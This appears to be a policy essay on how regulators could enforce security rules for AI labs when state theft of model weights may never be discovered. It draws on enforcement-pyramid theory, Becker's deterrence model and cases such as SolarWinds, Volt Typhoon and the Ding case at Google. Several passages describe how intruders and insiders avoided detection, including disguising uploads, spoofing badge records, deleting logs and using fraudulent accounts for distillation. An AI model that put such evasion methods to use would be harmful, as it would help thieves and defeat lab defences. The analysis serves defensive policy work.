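# Enforcing AI security rules when the theft of model weights may never be discovered

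## What is an enforcement pyramid, and what must a regulator see to use it?

An enforcement pyramid is a series of regulatory responses that starts with persuasion and rises to severe sanctions if a firm keeps failing to comply. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known account of the pyramid, as part of a wider theory that a regulator's response should depend on how the regulated firm behaves. Tax offices, consumer agencies and environmental regulators have since adopted versions of the pyramid.

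The enforcement pyramid seems suited to the companies that security rules for artificial intelligence (AI) would cover, because they are few, they deal with government repeatedly, and most would rather fix a problem than fight over it. But a regulator moves up the pyramid in response to failures it has seen, and the most important failure in AI security, a foreign state copying a powerful model, may leave no visible evidence.

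### What there is to steal

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. They hold the model's abilities, and whoever copies them can run it. RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, identified the weights as the part of an AI system to concentrate on guarding, because they condense what a lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) has spent on computing power, data and research. By the estimates RAND cited, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), according to RAND. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training begins, but RAND thought it might be possible to infer that from the weights.

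A state has reasons to steal a model besides the saving. A lab that serves its model over the internet can monitor what customers ask of it, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. If models come to matter for national security, their weights become an intelligence target, so RAND urged labs to plan for high-priority operations by nation-states, a threat that discussions of commercial security often leave out. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. Both leaks became news because the weights appeared online, but a state that wanted a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

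How much protection a lab needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. RAND therefore ranks protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker the lab could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers |
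| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

RAND acknowledges that its classes of attacker are points on a continuum, so the boundaries between them are rough. Even so, a lab at SL3 on this scale may be well run by ordinary commercial standards, and a state intelligence service may still get in.

### The climb, rung by rung

Ayres and Braithwaite's example pyramid has six layers. The size of each layer represents its share of enforcement activity, most of which happens at the bottom. To see how a regulator would move up the pyramid, suppose a rule lets staff reach the weights only through an interface that does not let them copy the file, and an inspector finds forty engineers at a lab with direct access.

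She begins with persuasion. She explains the rule and the reason for it, asks what is preventing compliance, and agrees a date for the repair. If the date passes and the engineers still have their access, she sends a warning letter stating the failure and what will follow. The next step is a civil penalty, a fine that needs no criminal conviction. If the lab pays but doesn't change its practices, she prosecutes. The sanction after prosecution is suspension of the lab's licence, which halts its business until it complies. The last is revocation of the licence, which ends the lab's permission to operate.

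The top two rungs assume that there is a licence to take away. Ayres and Braithwaite were defending the pyramid's form rather than these particular rungs, which they thought would suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes but not banking. A country that does not license AI labs would need a different top rung, perhaps a power to order a model offline. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. In it, the state begins by letting firms regulate themselves and, if the industry abuses that privilege, moves towards direct command, with automatic punishment at the peak.

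In the example, the inspector moves up only because the milder response has failed. In a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite describes this as a presumption in favour of the lower rungs. Once the lab closes off the direct access, she moves back down to talking. She bases each move on what she observes: first forty engineers with access, then the same forty a month later, and eventually none.

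### Why cooperate first

One argument for starting softly comes from game theory. John Scholz, whose work Ayres and Braithwaite took up, modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma between a firm that wants low costs and a regulator that wants compliance. In any single round, each side gains by exploiting the other's goodwill, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Scholz concluded that the regulator will often do best by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating while the firm complies, turning tough when it cheats, and forgiving it as soon as it reforms.

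In the usual textbook payoffs, which nobody has measured, a firm gets 3 points for a round in which it complies and the regulator cooperates, 5 for cheating a cooperative regulator, 1 for cheating under tough enforcement, and 0 for complying under tough enforcement. Over ten rounds against a tit-for-tat regulator, a firm that always complies scores 30. A firm that always cheats gets 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14. A firm that cheats only in the first round gets 0 in the second, when it complies under tough enforcement, and finishes with 29, one point less than if it had always complied.

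That arithmetic depends on two conditions. First, both sides must expect the relationship to continue, because a firm that knew the tenth round was the last could cheat in it and finish with 32. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a determined profit-seeker whom the regulator will meet only once. Second, the regulator must notice the cheating, because a firm that cheats undetected in all ten rounds collects 50.

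Braithwaite reached the same prescription through years of interviews and observation in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. The managers he met cared about money, and many also cared about doing right by patients or miners, or about obeying the law. Often the same person was ruthless one month and conscientious the next. Punishing managers who think of themselves as responsible insults them and makes them resist, while trusting managers who are thinking only of profit invites them to take advantage. With tit-for-tat, the regulator doesn't have to guess in advance which kind it is dealing with. Persuasion also takes much less of inspectors' time than prosecution, which leaves them more time for inspections.

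Ayres and Braithwaite also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience with American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 per cent of firms would comply with any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply as long as the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5 per cent was credible. This is one official's impression, and I would not rely on the exact figures. But if the proportions are even roughly right, a regulator that cannot catch the evaders risks losing the compliance of most other firms.

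### What the top rung is for

The theory's boldest claim is that a regulator with a very severe sanction available will seldom need to use it. A firm at the base of the pyramid weighs the cost of a repair against all the penalties above. Under tit-for-tat with one level of toughness, the firm can sometimes gain by stalling and bargaining for a more lenient deal, but in a pyramid, stalling leads to a harsher penalty. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* argues that a tall pyramid pushes most of the regulator's business down to the base, where talk is enough, while a flat one pushes much less.

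Severe sanctions are not enough by themselves. A regulator whose only power is to close a lab cannot credibly threaten closure over forty stray access permissions, and the lab knows it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting authority that can do little except take a television station off the air. Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, calls a range of sanctions with a large gap above the warnings a "broken pyramid", and thinks it arguably worse than having no formal sanctions at all. He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, which lets the regulator use compliance notices, written undertakings, prohibition orders and fixed payment notices before it has to prosecute.

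There is less evidence than the idea's fame suggests that regulators can secure compliance by having severe penalties they rarely use. The idea grew out of a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, in which one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. Braithwaite acknowledged that the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals any better than the rest, and he offered the theory as something to test. This is a problem for any field in which violations are hard to find, because an agency that has scared its industry into complying looks, from the outside, much like one that never learns of violations.

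### Breach, noncompliance and strength

A regulator of AI security could look for at least three things, which people often fail to distinguish when they talk about a "security failure". The first is a breach, which is an actual intrusion or theft, whether or not anyone knows of it. The second is noncompliance, which is failure to keep a required safeguard, even if no breach follows. The third is the strength of a lab's defences, meaning which attackers they would really stop, and RAND's levels are meant to grade this.

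Suppose that a lab keeps every safeguard the rules require. Its engineers work through the copy-resistant interface, it restricts and logs access, and it passes each inspection. A foreign intelligence service then recruits one of its system administrators, exploits a software flaw unknown to defenders, and copies the weights over several weeks. The lab complied with the rules and was still breached, because its defences would have stopped a criminal gang but could not stop an intelligence service.

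A second lab is grossly noncompliant and its defences are feeble. It lets hundreds of employees download the weights to their laptops and never reads its access logs. Yet nobody steals the weights, perhaps because the state that might have tried was after another company's model or had its best people busy elsewhere.

A regulator that moved up its pyramid whenever it saw a breach would punish the first lab and leave the second alone. This would happen even if every theft were discovered the next morning, because a theft depends on the attacker's choices as well as the lab's care. To use invented figures, suppose a lab with the required safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of theft in a year, a lab without them has a 40 per cent chance, and the regulator starts out thinking a lab is equally likely to be either kind. A theft should move the odds to four to one that the lab lacks the safeguards.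 That is useful evidence, but one time in five the regulator would be blaming a lab that had complied. A year without a theft should move the odds only to three to two that the lab has the safeguards, which is too weak a reason to leave it alone.

Compliance is also an imperfect guide to the strength of a lab's security. Rule-makers can require only the safeguards they have thought of, so a lab that follows every rule may still have weaknesses that attackers can find. A lab may also break a rule that adds almost nothing to its protection. Strength is the hardest of the three to observe. When RAND assessed which classes of attacker could carry out which kinds of attack, it used rough, rounded averages of expert opinion. It had interviewed 32 experts for the study, and they sometimes disagreed significantly. Using averages seems reasonable to me given how little else there was to go on, but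 a firm about to lose its licence will want stronger evidence.

The pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite describe responds mostly to noncompliance, and their inspectors had good ways of seeing it. A nursing-home inspector could walk in and find residents tied to their chairs. In the United States and Australia, inspections rarely went by without an employee giving the team a useful tip, and mine safety managers would steer an inspector to the hazard and then to the files showing that head office had ignored it. People tell friendly inspectors things, which is one of the better arguments for a friendly manner. But those informants all knew about the faults they reported. An engineer can report that forty of her colleagues have access they should not have, but not a theft that nobody in the building knows has happened.

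### Counting what nobody sees

In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008), two legal scholars at the London School of Economics, argue that theories of enforcement offered far more guidance on how to respond to a violation than on how to find one. They break enforcement into five tasks: detecting undesirable or noncompliant behaviour, responding by developing suitable rules and tools, enforcing by applying them, assessing whether they work, and modifying the approach if they do not. The pyramid is chiefly a guide to responding and enforcing, and Baldwin and Black doubt that climbing it step by step suits potentially catastrophic risks. All the later tasks depend on detection, and they conclude that neither tit-for-tat nor any other strategy can deal with behaviour that goes undetected.

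Their main example is sea fishing in England, as the National Audit Office, the British public spending watchdog, described it in 2003. Boats move over a vast area and can land their catch at many places. Inspection at sea is expensive, and the budget covered only a very small share of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied heavily on fishermen to report their own catches, and under-reporting was extensive. The auditors concluded that the number of undetected infringements was "impossible to determine".

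Unrecorded fishing also made the data that fisheries inspectors used to analyse risk and aim their patrols unreliable. The government department in charge could not assess its performance by comparing the violations it had caught with all those that had occurred, so it measured its own activity instead: inspections at sea, visits to ports, prosecutions, and the probability that a boat would meet an inspector. The state of the fish stocks was a more direct measure of success, but stocks rise and fall for many reasons besides enforcement. The department therefore could not judge whether it needed new methods. Even the lower levels of the pyramid required solid evidence, as inspectors issued written warnings only where the same evidence would probably have stood up in court.

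Baldwin and Black also argue that a regulator needs to know both how far firms are breaking its rules and how far the rules would fall short of their objective even if every firm kept them. Fishermen who stayed within their quotas by throwing dead fish back into the sea were complying, but this did not save the fish. The same lesson applies to the compliant lab in the example above.

AI labs are easier to inspect than trawlers because there are few of them and their addresses are public. A regulator with a modest budget could visit every one and hope to count cases of noncompliance. Breaches are harder to count because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas illegal fishing at least reduces the number of fish in the sea. Baldwin and Black mention that a pesticide regulator may be able to get round the problem of counting violations by testing for residues in water. Is there an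 equivalent test for stolen weights, and could a regulator fairly fine or close a lab based on the results?

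## Why might nobody learn that model weights were stolen?

A regulator can test a river for pesticide without relying on what farmers report, but it can't test for stolen weights in the same way because they don't end up anywhere public. The lab still has its file, since the thief takes only a copy. A state that has stolen the weights gains by keeping quiet, and it can run them on computers that only it can inspect.

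The only evidence at the lab is whatever the copying left behind, such as an entry in an access log, a large transfer of data to an unfamiliar address, or an administrator login at four in the morning. Staff can easily mistake these for routine activity, because a lab regularly copies its own weights to the servers that run the model for customers and to the researchers who test it. An intruder with administrator access may also be able to delete the log entry, and many companies delete old logs anyway to save on storage.

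Some thieves have to reveal themselves. A gang that steals files for ransom must tell the victim what it has. Criminals who hijack a company's paid access to AI models, which investigators at Google call LLMjacking, leave the victim with a bill. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. A state that steals weights for its own use pays for the electricity to run them, so the victim receives neither a ransom demand nor a bill. The state also benefits from secrecy. A lab that doesn't know about the theft has no special reason to fix the weakness, so the state may be able to steal the next model the same way. Discovery could bring sanctions or retaliation, and would warn the victim's government to prepare for whatever the model can do.

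A thief can also use the copy privately, without the monitoring that a lab applies to its customers. A ministry could use it to find software flaws, sort intercepted messages or help train a domestic model, and the people affected would have no obvious way to tell which model was used. A small team can keep this secret more easily than a company with millions of users, whose engineers change jobs and whose product outsiders will compare with the original. The thieves who most value secrecy will therefore also tend to use the copy in ways that give outsiders little to examine.

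### Copying a model's answers leaves more evidence

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without touching the weights. In distillation, a developer asks one model many questions and trains another on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, covers unauthorised distillation, in which developers in a rival country use false accounts or get round a lab's restrictions to collect answers on a large scale. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI warned publicly that AI companies based in China were doing this to leading American models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

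Distillation is easier to document than the theft of weights because every question goes to a server run by the developer or one of its business partners. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, and blamed three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look odd in any single account, but a developer can compare accounts by their payment details, network addresses and patterns of questions. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, CNAS reports.

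Even so, the developer may see only part of a campaign. The published counts cover only campaigns that somebody detected and disclosed, and CNAS thinks the true volume is probably far larger. A customer who reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the questions to Amazon, whose privacy promises may keep Anthropic from seeing them. If a campaign is spread over several such services, each company sees only a fragment. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also described the use of proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from.

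But in all these cases an American company handled the requests, and an investigator with the right permissions might still be able to reconstruct them. When weights are stolen, the lab can no longer observe the thief once the copy has left its systems. If MiniMax had run a stolen copy of Claude on its own machines and put its questions to that, Anthropic would have had no account activity to examine.

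### How state intrusions have come to light

Other intrusions by state intelligence services are the closest guide to how long a state could hide such a theft. Three of the best documented lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Intrusion | Time before discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, discovered in 2020 | About 15 months | FireEye, a security company that was also a victim |
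| US government email at Microsoft, 2023 | About a month | The State Department, a customer |
| Volt Typhoon, publicly described from 2023 | At least five years in some networks | The FBI, in one well-documented case |

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, entered the company's systems in September 2019. The following spring they hid a back door in an update that up to 18,000 customers downloaded, and used it to get deeper into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They might have gone undiscovered for longer if they had not also broken into FireEye, which investigated intrusions. In late 2020 FireEye's staff asked about a second phone registered to an employee's account, learned that the employee had not registered it, and traced the intrusion to the SolarWinds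 update.

The Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic from its own SolarWinds server about six months before the breach was publicly disclosed. Zetter (2023), in *DOJ Detected SolarWinds Breach Months Before Public Disclosure*, reported that the department called in outside investigators and SolarWinds looked for a flaw in its product, but nobody recognised what they were dealing with. A lab might likewise notice a strange connection, investigate it in good faith and end the investigation without learning that its weights had been stolen.

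In the Microsoft case, a group linked to China had obtained a digital signing key that let it forge the credentials for opening mailboxes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, found that the group had read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and taken about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. State Department analysts detected the intrusion in June 2023 because they had written a custom alert and because the department paid for a more expensive licence with more detailed logs. Customers on cheaper licences did not get the logs that revealed the intrusion.

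The signing key is a closer parallel to model weights than the emails are, because it was a secret file whose value lay in what its holder could do with it. Microsoft did not notice the loss of the key, and the board reported that the company still could not establish how or when the group had obtained it. Microsoft learned that someone had the key only because the group used it on Microsoft's own servers, against a customer that was watching for intrusions. Someone who steals model weights can use them without ever returning to the developer's systems.

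Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water systems, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. It used administrative tools already on its victims' networks, so its activity looked like their own staff's, and it did not need to do any damage while it waited. In February 2024 US agencies and their allies said it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It had been inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days, and the managers learned of it when the FBI called. Five years of access would let a thief copy each new model as the lab finished it. But copying weights need not take long, and a thief who copied them once and left would give defenders less time to notice than Volt Typhoon did.

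### Why average discovery times look reassuring

Commercial figures suggest that companies find intruders much faster than this. *M-Trends 2025*, an annual report from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, covers the intrusions it investigated in 2024. The median time from an intruder's entry to discovery was 11 days, down from 416 in 2011. Some of that drop reflects better detection, since companies have better monitoring software and more people to watch it. But in 57 per cent of the 2024 cases, the victim first heard of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation, such as the police, a security company or the attacker.

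Ransom attacks lower the median time to discovery because the attackers deliberately reveal themselves. Mandiant's median was 5 days when the intruder told the victim, usually through a ransom note, and 26 days when another outsider did. A state thief who wanted no ransom would not send a note, so the victim would lose the quickest of these ways to find out.

The larger problem is that Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that somebody has found. Suppose ten companies each have one intruder. Five companies find theirs, after 5, 8, 11, 30 and 200 days, and the other five never do. The published median would be 11 days, although half of the intruders would still be undetected after 200 days. If an investigator instead found a sixth intruder after 900 days, the published median would rise to about 20 days, and detection would appear to have got worse even though it had improved.

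Nobody can correct the figure by adding the missing cases either, because nobody knows how many there are. The fisheries auditors had the same difficulty with unreported catches. Mandiant's data show at most that, among victims who notice, half do so within two weeks, and those victims include many whose attackers wanted to be noticed. A regulator of AI labs would be badly mistaken to conclude that a typical victim notices within two weeks.

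### What has come to light at AI companies

The few known cases at AI companies give some idea of what it takes for a lab to notice a theft. The longest involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to the original indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. The charges do not allege that he took any weights. Prosecutors said in the indictment that he pasted material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

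Google did not find these uploads until some 19 months after the first of them. According to the indictment, it noticed a smaller batch in December 2023, after the main copying had ended. Ding told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted what he had taken. He resigned later that month. After that, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investors' conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up, and only then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. Google referred the case to law enforcement, according to Newser's *Feds* (2024), and the FBI searched his home in January 2024.

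A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had known or intended, while he was copying, that China's government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

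Ding took some care to cover his tracks. Prosecutors said he had an intern scan his badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. But he also advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to investors under his own name. In his August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though at the sentencing he also called it systematic and brazen. A trained agent would probably have stayed away from the investors' conference, and Google, which has some of the best security staff in the industry, might then have had no reason to look back through his records.

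At OpenAI, the delay was in disclosing a break-in. In 2023 an outside hacker took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that were open to the whole company, according to a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express. Metz (2024), in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, made the break-in public in the *New York Times* in July 2024. Metz reported that executives had told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because no customer information had been taken and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right about the hacker, but no regulator could have checked for 15 months. Whether a duty to report would have changed this is a question of disclosure law more than of detection.

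OpenAI was much quicker to find a physical device. On 30 September 2026 its staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* that OpenAI concluded someone had installed it about two days earlier. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. The case became public four days later.

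Prosecutors have since alleged that Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox, photographed confidential material and had ties to the Saudi government, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. The law presumes him innocent. If the allegations are true, the recorder that exposed him, which was behind a television, was the only part of the operation that someone could find by searching the room. The alleged uploads became public nearly eight weeks after the recorder was found.

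Security researchers have also broken into AI companies and then announced it. In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the one that stores most of its code. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings. In October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the accessed data as some business contact information and basic account records. Other intruders could have used similar weaknesses without telling anyone.

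### The public record on weights

None of these people is known to have taken the weights of a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment of AI risks chaired by Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto a public forum in March 2023, but Meta had been sending the weights to approved researchers, so nobody had to break in to get them.

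The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, and it did not involve a lab's flagship model. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. On 9 November it said the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited number of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, specifies that the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights. Inc. Russia also lists weights among the data compromised in a separate break-in at Fireworks on 24 October.

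Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group and did not say who was behind the second. Access does not prove that the intruders copied anything, and the word "incomplete" leaves doubt about whether they got anything they could run. This is at most a partial case of weight theft, and it is not a case of a state taking a leading lab's best model. No one appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of that kind by late November 2026.

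The Fireworks case is still useful because the company's account changed. In its first statement, in early October, Fireworks reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, as 林 notes. About a month later, after an outside security company had investigated, it reported that there had been such access. Fireworks had known about the intrusion from the start and had good reason to look for this. By Greig's account, it told Notion, one of its customers, about the incident on 2 November and warned it on 6 November that intruders might have had access to customer data. If a regulator had closed its inquiry after the first statement, it would have recorded an intrusion with no loss of models.

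### Two readings of the silence

No theft of model weights by a state has been confirmed. This may be because none has happened, either because defences have held or because attackers have preferred other targets. It may also be that a state has stolen weights and nobody in a position to say so has noticed.

There is reasonable evidence that weights are harder to steal than a lab's other secrets. American labs have invested heavily in guarding their weights, according to CNAS, and some have put them behind stronger barriers than their other secrets. OpenAI says that the code store the Hacktron researchers reached does not contain weights, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores under strict controls. A large model's weights also take up far more space than a few hundred PDFs, which makes them harder to smuggle out.

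Attackers may also want other things more than weights. Ding took designs for the machinery that trains models, and the 2023 hacker took details of how OpenAI had built a model. A developer that wants to make its own models can use such knowledge for years, while a set of weights loses much of its value as better models appear. Developers can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which is less risky than stealing the weights. The scale of distillation is weak evidence against theft, because a company with a stolen copy of Claude would have little reason to question the original through thousands of fake accounts. But this applies only to the companies doing the distilling. An intelligence service with a copy might refuse to share it with a commercial developer, because a public product could reveal the theft.

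The case for the second explanation rests mainly on how strong the possible attackers are. Bengio and colleagues warn that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable ones, and the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights from such attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Some OpenAI staff have been raising concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily, according to five people familiar with its practices who spoke to Reuters. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security", as quoted by The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers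 to work on its security infrastructure. These complaints concern research secrets in general, so they are weaker evidence about the weights, which OpenAI says it guards more closely.

A theft could also stay hidden from the public, and perhaps from the regulator, even when somebody knows about it. A lab may decide, as OpenAI did in 2023, that an intrusion is not serious enough to announce. A Western intelligence service might discover a stolen model by spying on the thief, then say nothing to protect its source.

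The two explanations may each be right about different attackers. Criminals tend to reveal themselves when they ask for money, and a careless insider like Ding is likely to make a mistake eventually, so the lack of a confirmed case is fair evidence that such people have not been stealing the best models. It is much weaker evidence about a skilled intelligence service, and how much weaker depends on how often such thefts are discovered, which nobody has measured. There has also been little time to discover them. If a state had copied GPT-4's weights when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and had then stayed hidden for at least five years, as Volt Typhoon did in some American networks, the theft would not come to light until at least March 2028.

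## What happens to penalties and escalation when thefts are rarely discovered?

A regulator that seldom learns of thefts can try to compensate by punishing the few it does learn of more heavily. Becker (1974) gives the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment*, an economics essay first published in 1968 that treats breaking the law as a gamble. An offender who gains Y from an offence and faces a probability p of a penalty f ends up with Y − f if the authorities convict him and Y if they don't. If he cares only about the average result, he values the gamble at Y − pf. The deterrent is therefore pf, the probability of punishment times its size. A 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine deters him exactly as much as a certain fine of $100,000.

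Catching offenders costs money, while a fine moves money from the offender to everyone else. If all offenders cared only about the average penalty, Becker concluded, the cheapest policy would be to let the chance of conviction, p, fall almost to zero and raise the fine, f, to match. But he doubted that they do. People with experience of the courts generally believe that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and the studies of seven American felonies that Becker cites usually found the same. In his model, people who like taking risks behave this way. The executives of a lab racing to build the best model may respond similarly, because if they have already staked the company on winning, a small extra chance of ruin may not worry them much.

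Becker also discusses Jeremy Bentham's rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker thought this was right only where the authorities cannot change the probability of punishment. Where they can choose both the probability and the severity, they often do best to raise both together, as they do for murder. With model weights, the discovery rate depends heavily on the skill of a foreign intelligence service, so Bentham's rule comes close to applying to a regulator that relies on discovered thefts.

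### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A weak lab, which lacks the required safeguards, has a 20 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen. A strong lab, which has the safeguards, has a 5 per cent chance. Somebody eventually discovers 5 per cent of thefts at either kind of lab. The safeguards cost a lab $300 million a year, after subtracting what it saves by losing fewer models.

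A weak lab has a 20 per cent chance of a theft each year, and a theft has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered. Its chance of a discovered theft is therefore 1 per cent a year, or about once in 100 years. For a strong lab, the chance is 0.25 per cent a year, or about once in 400 years. A regulator responsible for five weak labs could expect about 20 thefts over 20 years and would learn of one.

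Suppose the regulator investigates each discovered theft and fines the lab only if it lacked the safeguards. A weak lab then faces a 1 per cent chance of the fine each year, and a strong lab faces none. The fine must reach $30 billion for the average yearly penalty to match the $300 million that the weak lab saves.

If the regulator cannot tell after a theft whether the lab had the safeguards, it could fine any lab where a theft is discovered. Good security would then reduce the yearly chance of a fine by only 0.75 percentage points, from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. For that reduction to justify the $300 million the lab spends on security, the fine must rise to $40 billion. A lab with good security would still pay an average of $100 million a year in fines, on top of the cost of its security.

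Both fines are inversely proportional to the discovery rate, so halving the rate doubles them.

| Share of thefts discovered | Discovered theft at a weak lab | Fine needed, noncompliant labs only | Fine needed, any discovered theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Once in 5 years | $1.5 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | Once in 10 years | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| 20% | Once in 25 years | $7.5 billion | $10 billion |
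| 5% | Once in 100 years | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 1% | Once in 500 years | $150 billion | $200 billion |

If every theft were discovered, the fine would be $1.5 billion, which would be painful but which a large company could pay. If only 1 per cent were discovered, the fine would have to be a hundred times larger, or $150 billion. A legislature would have to choose a row of this table without knowing the true discovery rate. If it assumed that one theft in five is discovered and set the fine at $7.5 billion, but the true rate was 1 per cent, a weak lab would face an average penalty of $15 million a year, a twentieth of what it saves by neglecting security.

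### Why the fine would fail

A $30 billion fine may be more than the lab can pay. A lab with $10 billion in assets can lose only $10 billion, however large the fine, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything costs it an average of $100 million a year. It would still save money by leaving its security weak. For a $10 billion penalty to deter this lab, the discovery rate would have to be 15 per cent, three times the rate in the example.

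Delayed discovery weakens the penalty further. A theft by an intruder as patient as Volt Typhoon might come to light five years after the security failure. A lab that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year would treat a $30 billion fine imposed then as if it were about $19 billion. The fine would need to be about $48 billion to have the same effect as an immediate $30 billion fine. The executives who chose not to spend the $300 million may also have left by then.

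Courts may refuse to impose a very large fine. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, and that England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had the death penalty for less serious crimes but seldom carried it out. If doubling a fine makes a court half as likely to impose it, the lab's average penalty stays the same. A lab whose weights a foreign state has stolen is also the victim of a crime, and its lawyers would remind the court of this.

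Legislators are often reluctant to authorise even modest fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give the example of American states that limit the penalty for an environmental violation to an amount such as $5,000 a day. A lab fined $5,000 every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million. A government that imposed a fine large enough to bankrupt a lab could close one of its own leading developers just after a rival state had copied that developer's best model.

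The $40 billion fine would also punish labs that followed the rules. If 30 per cent of labs are weak, the strong labs would pay about 37 per cent of the fines, because they outnumber the weak ones even though each has fewer thefts. In a later lecture, Becker added the likelihood of punishing innocent people to the things a state should weigh when choosing between better detection and harsher punishment. A very large fine on discovered thefts would also give every lab a reason not to look too carefully for intruders.

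### What a year without a theft shows

Becker's arithmetic concerns the penalty a lab expects to pay. A regulator using an enforcement pyramid also has to decide which labs to treat more severely, which requires evidence about each lab. Under the same invented numbers, a record of discovered thefts would provide little of that evidence.

If 300 of 1,000 labs are weak, the regulator starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that any given lab is weak. In a year, it would expect to learn of 3 thefts at the weak labs and 1.75 at the strong ones. Any given weak lab is therefore four times as likely as a strong one to have a discovered theft, so a discovery raises the suspicion from 30 to about 63 per cent. That is a good reason to inspect the lab, but hardly enough to revoke its licence.
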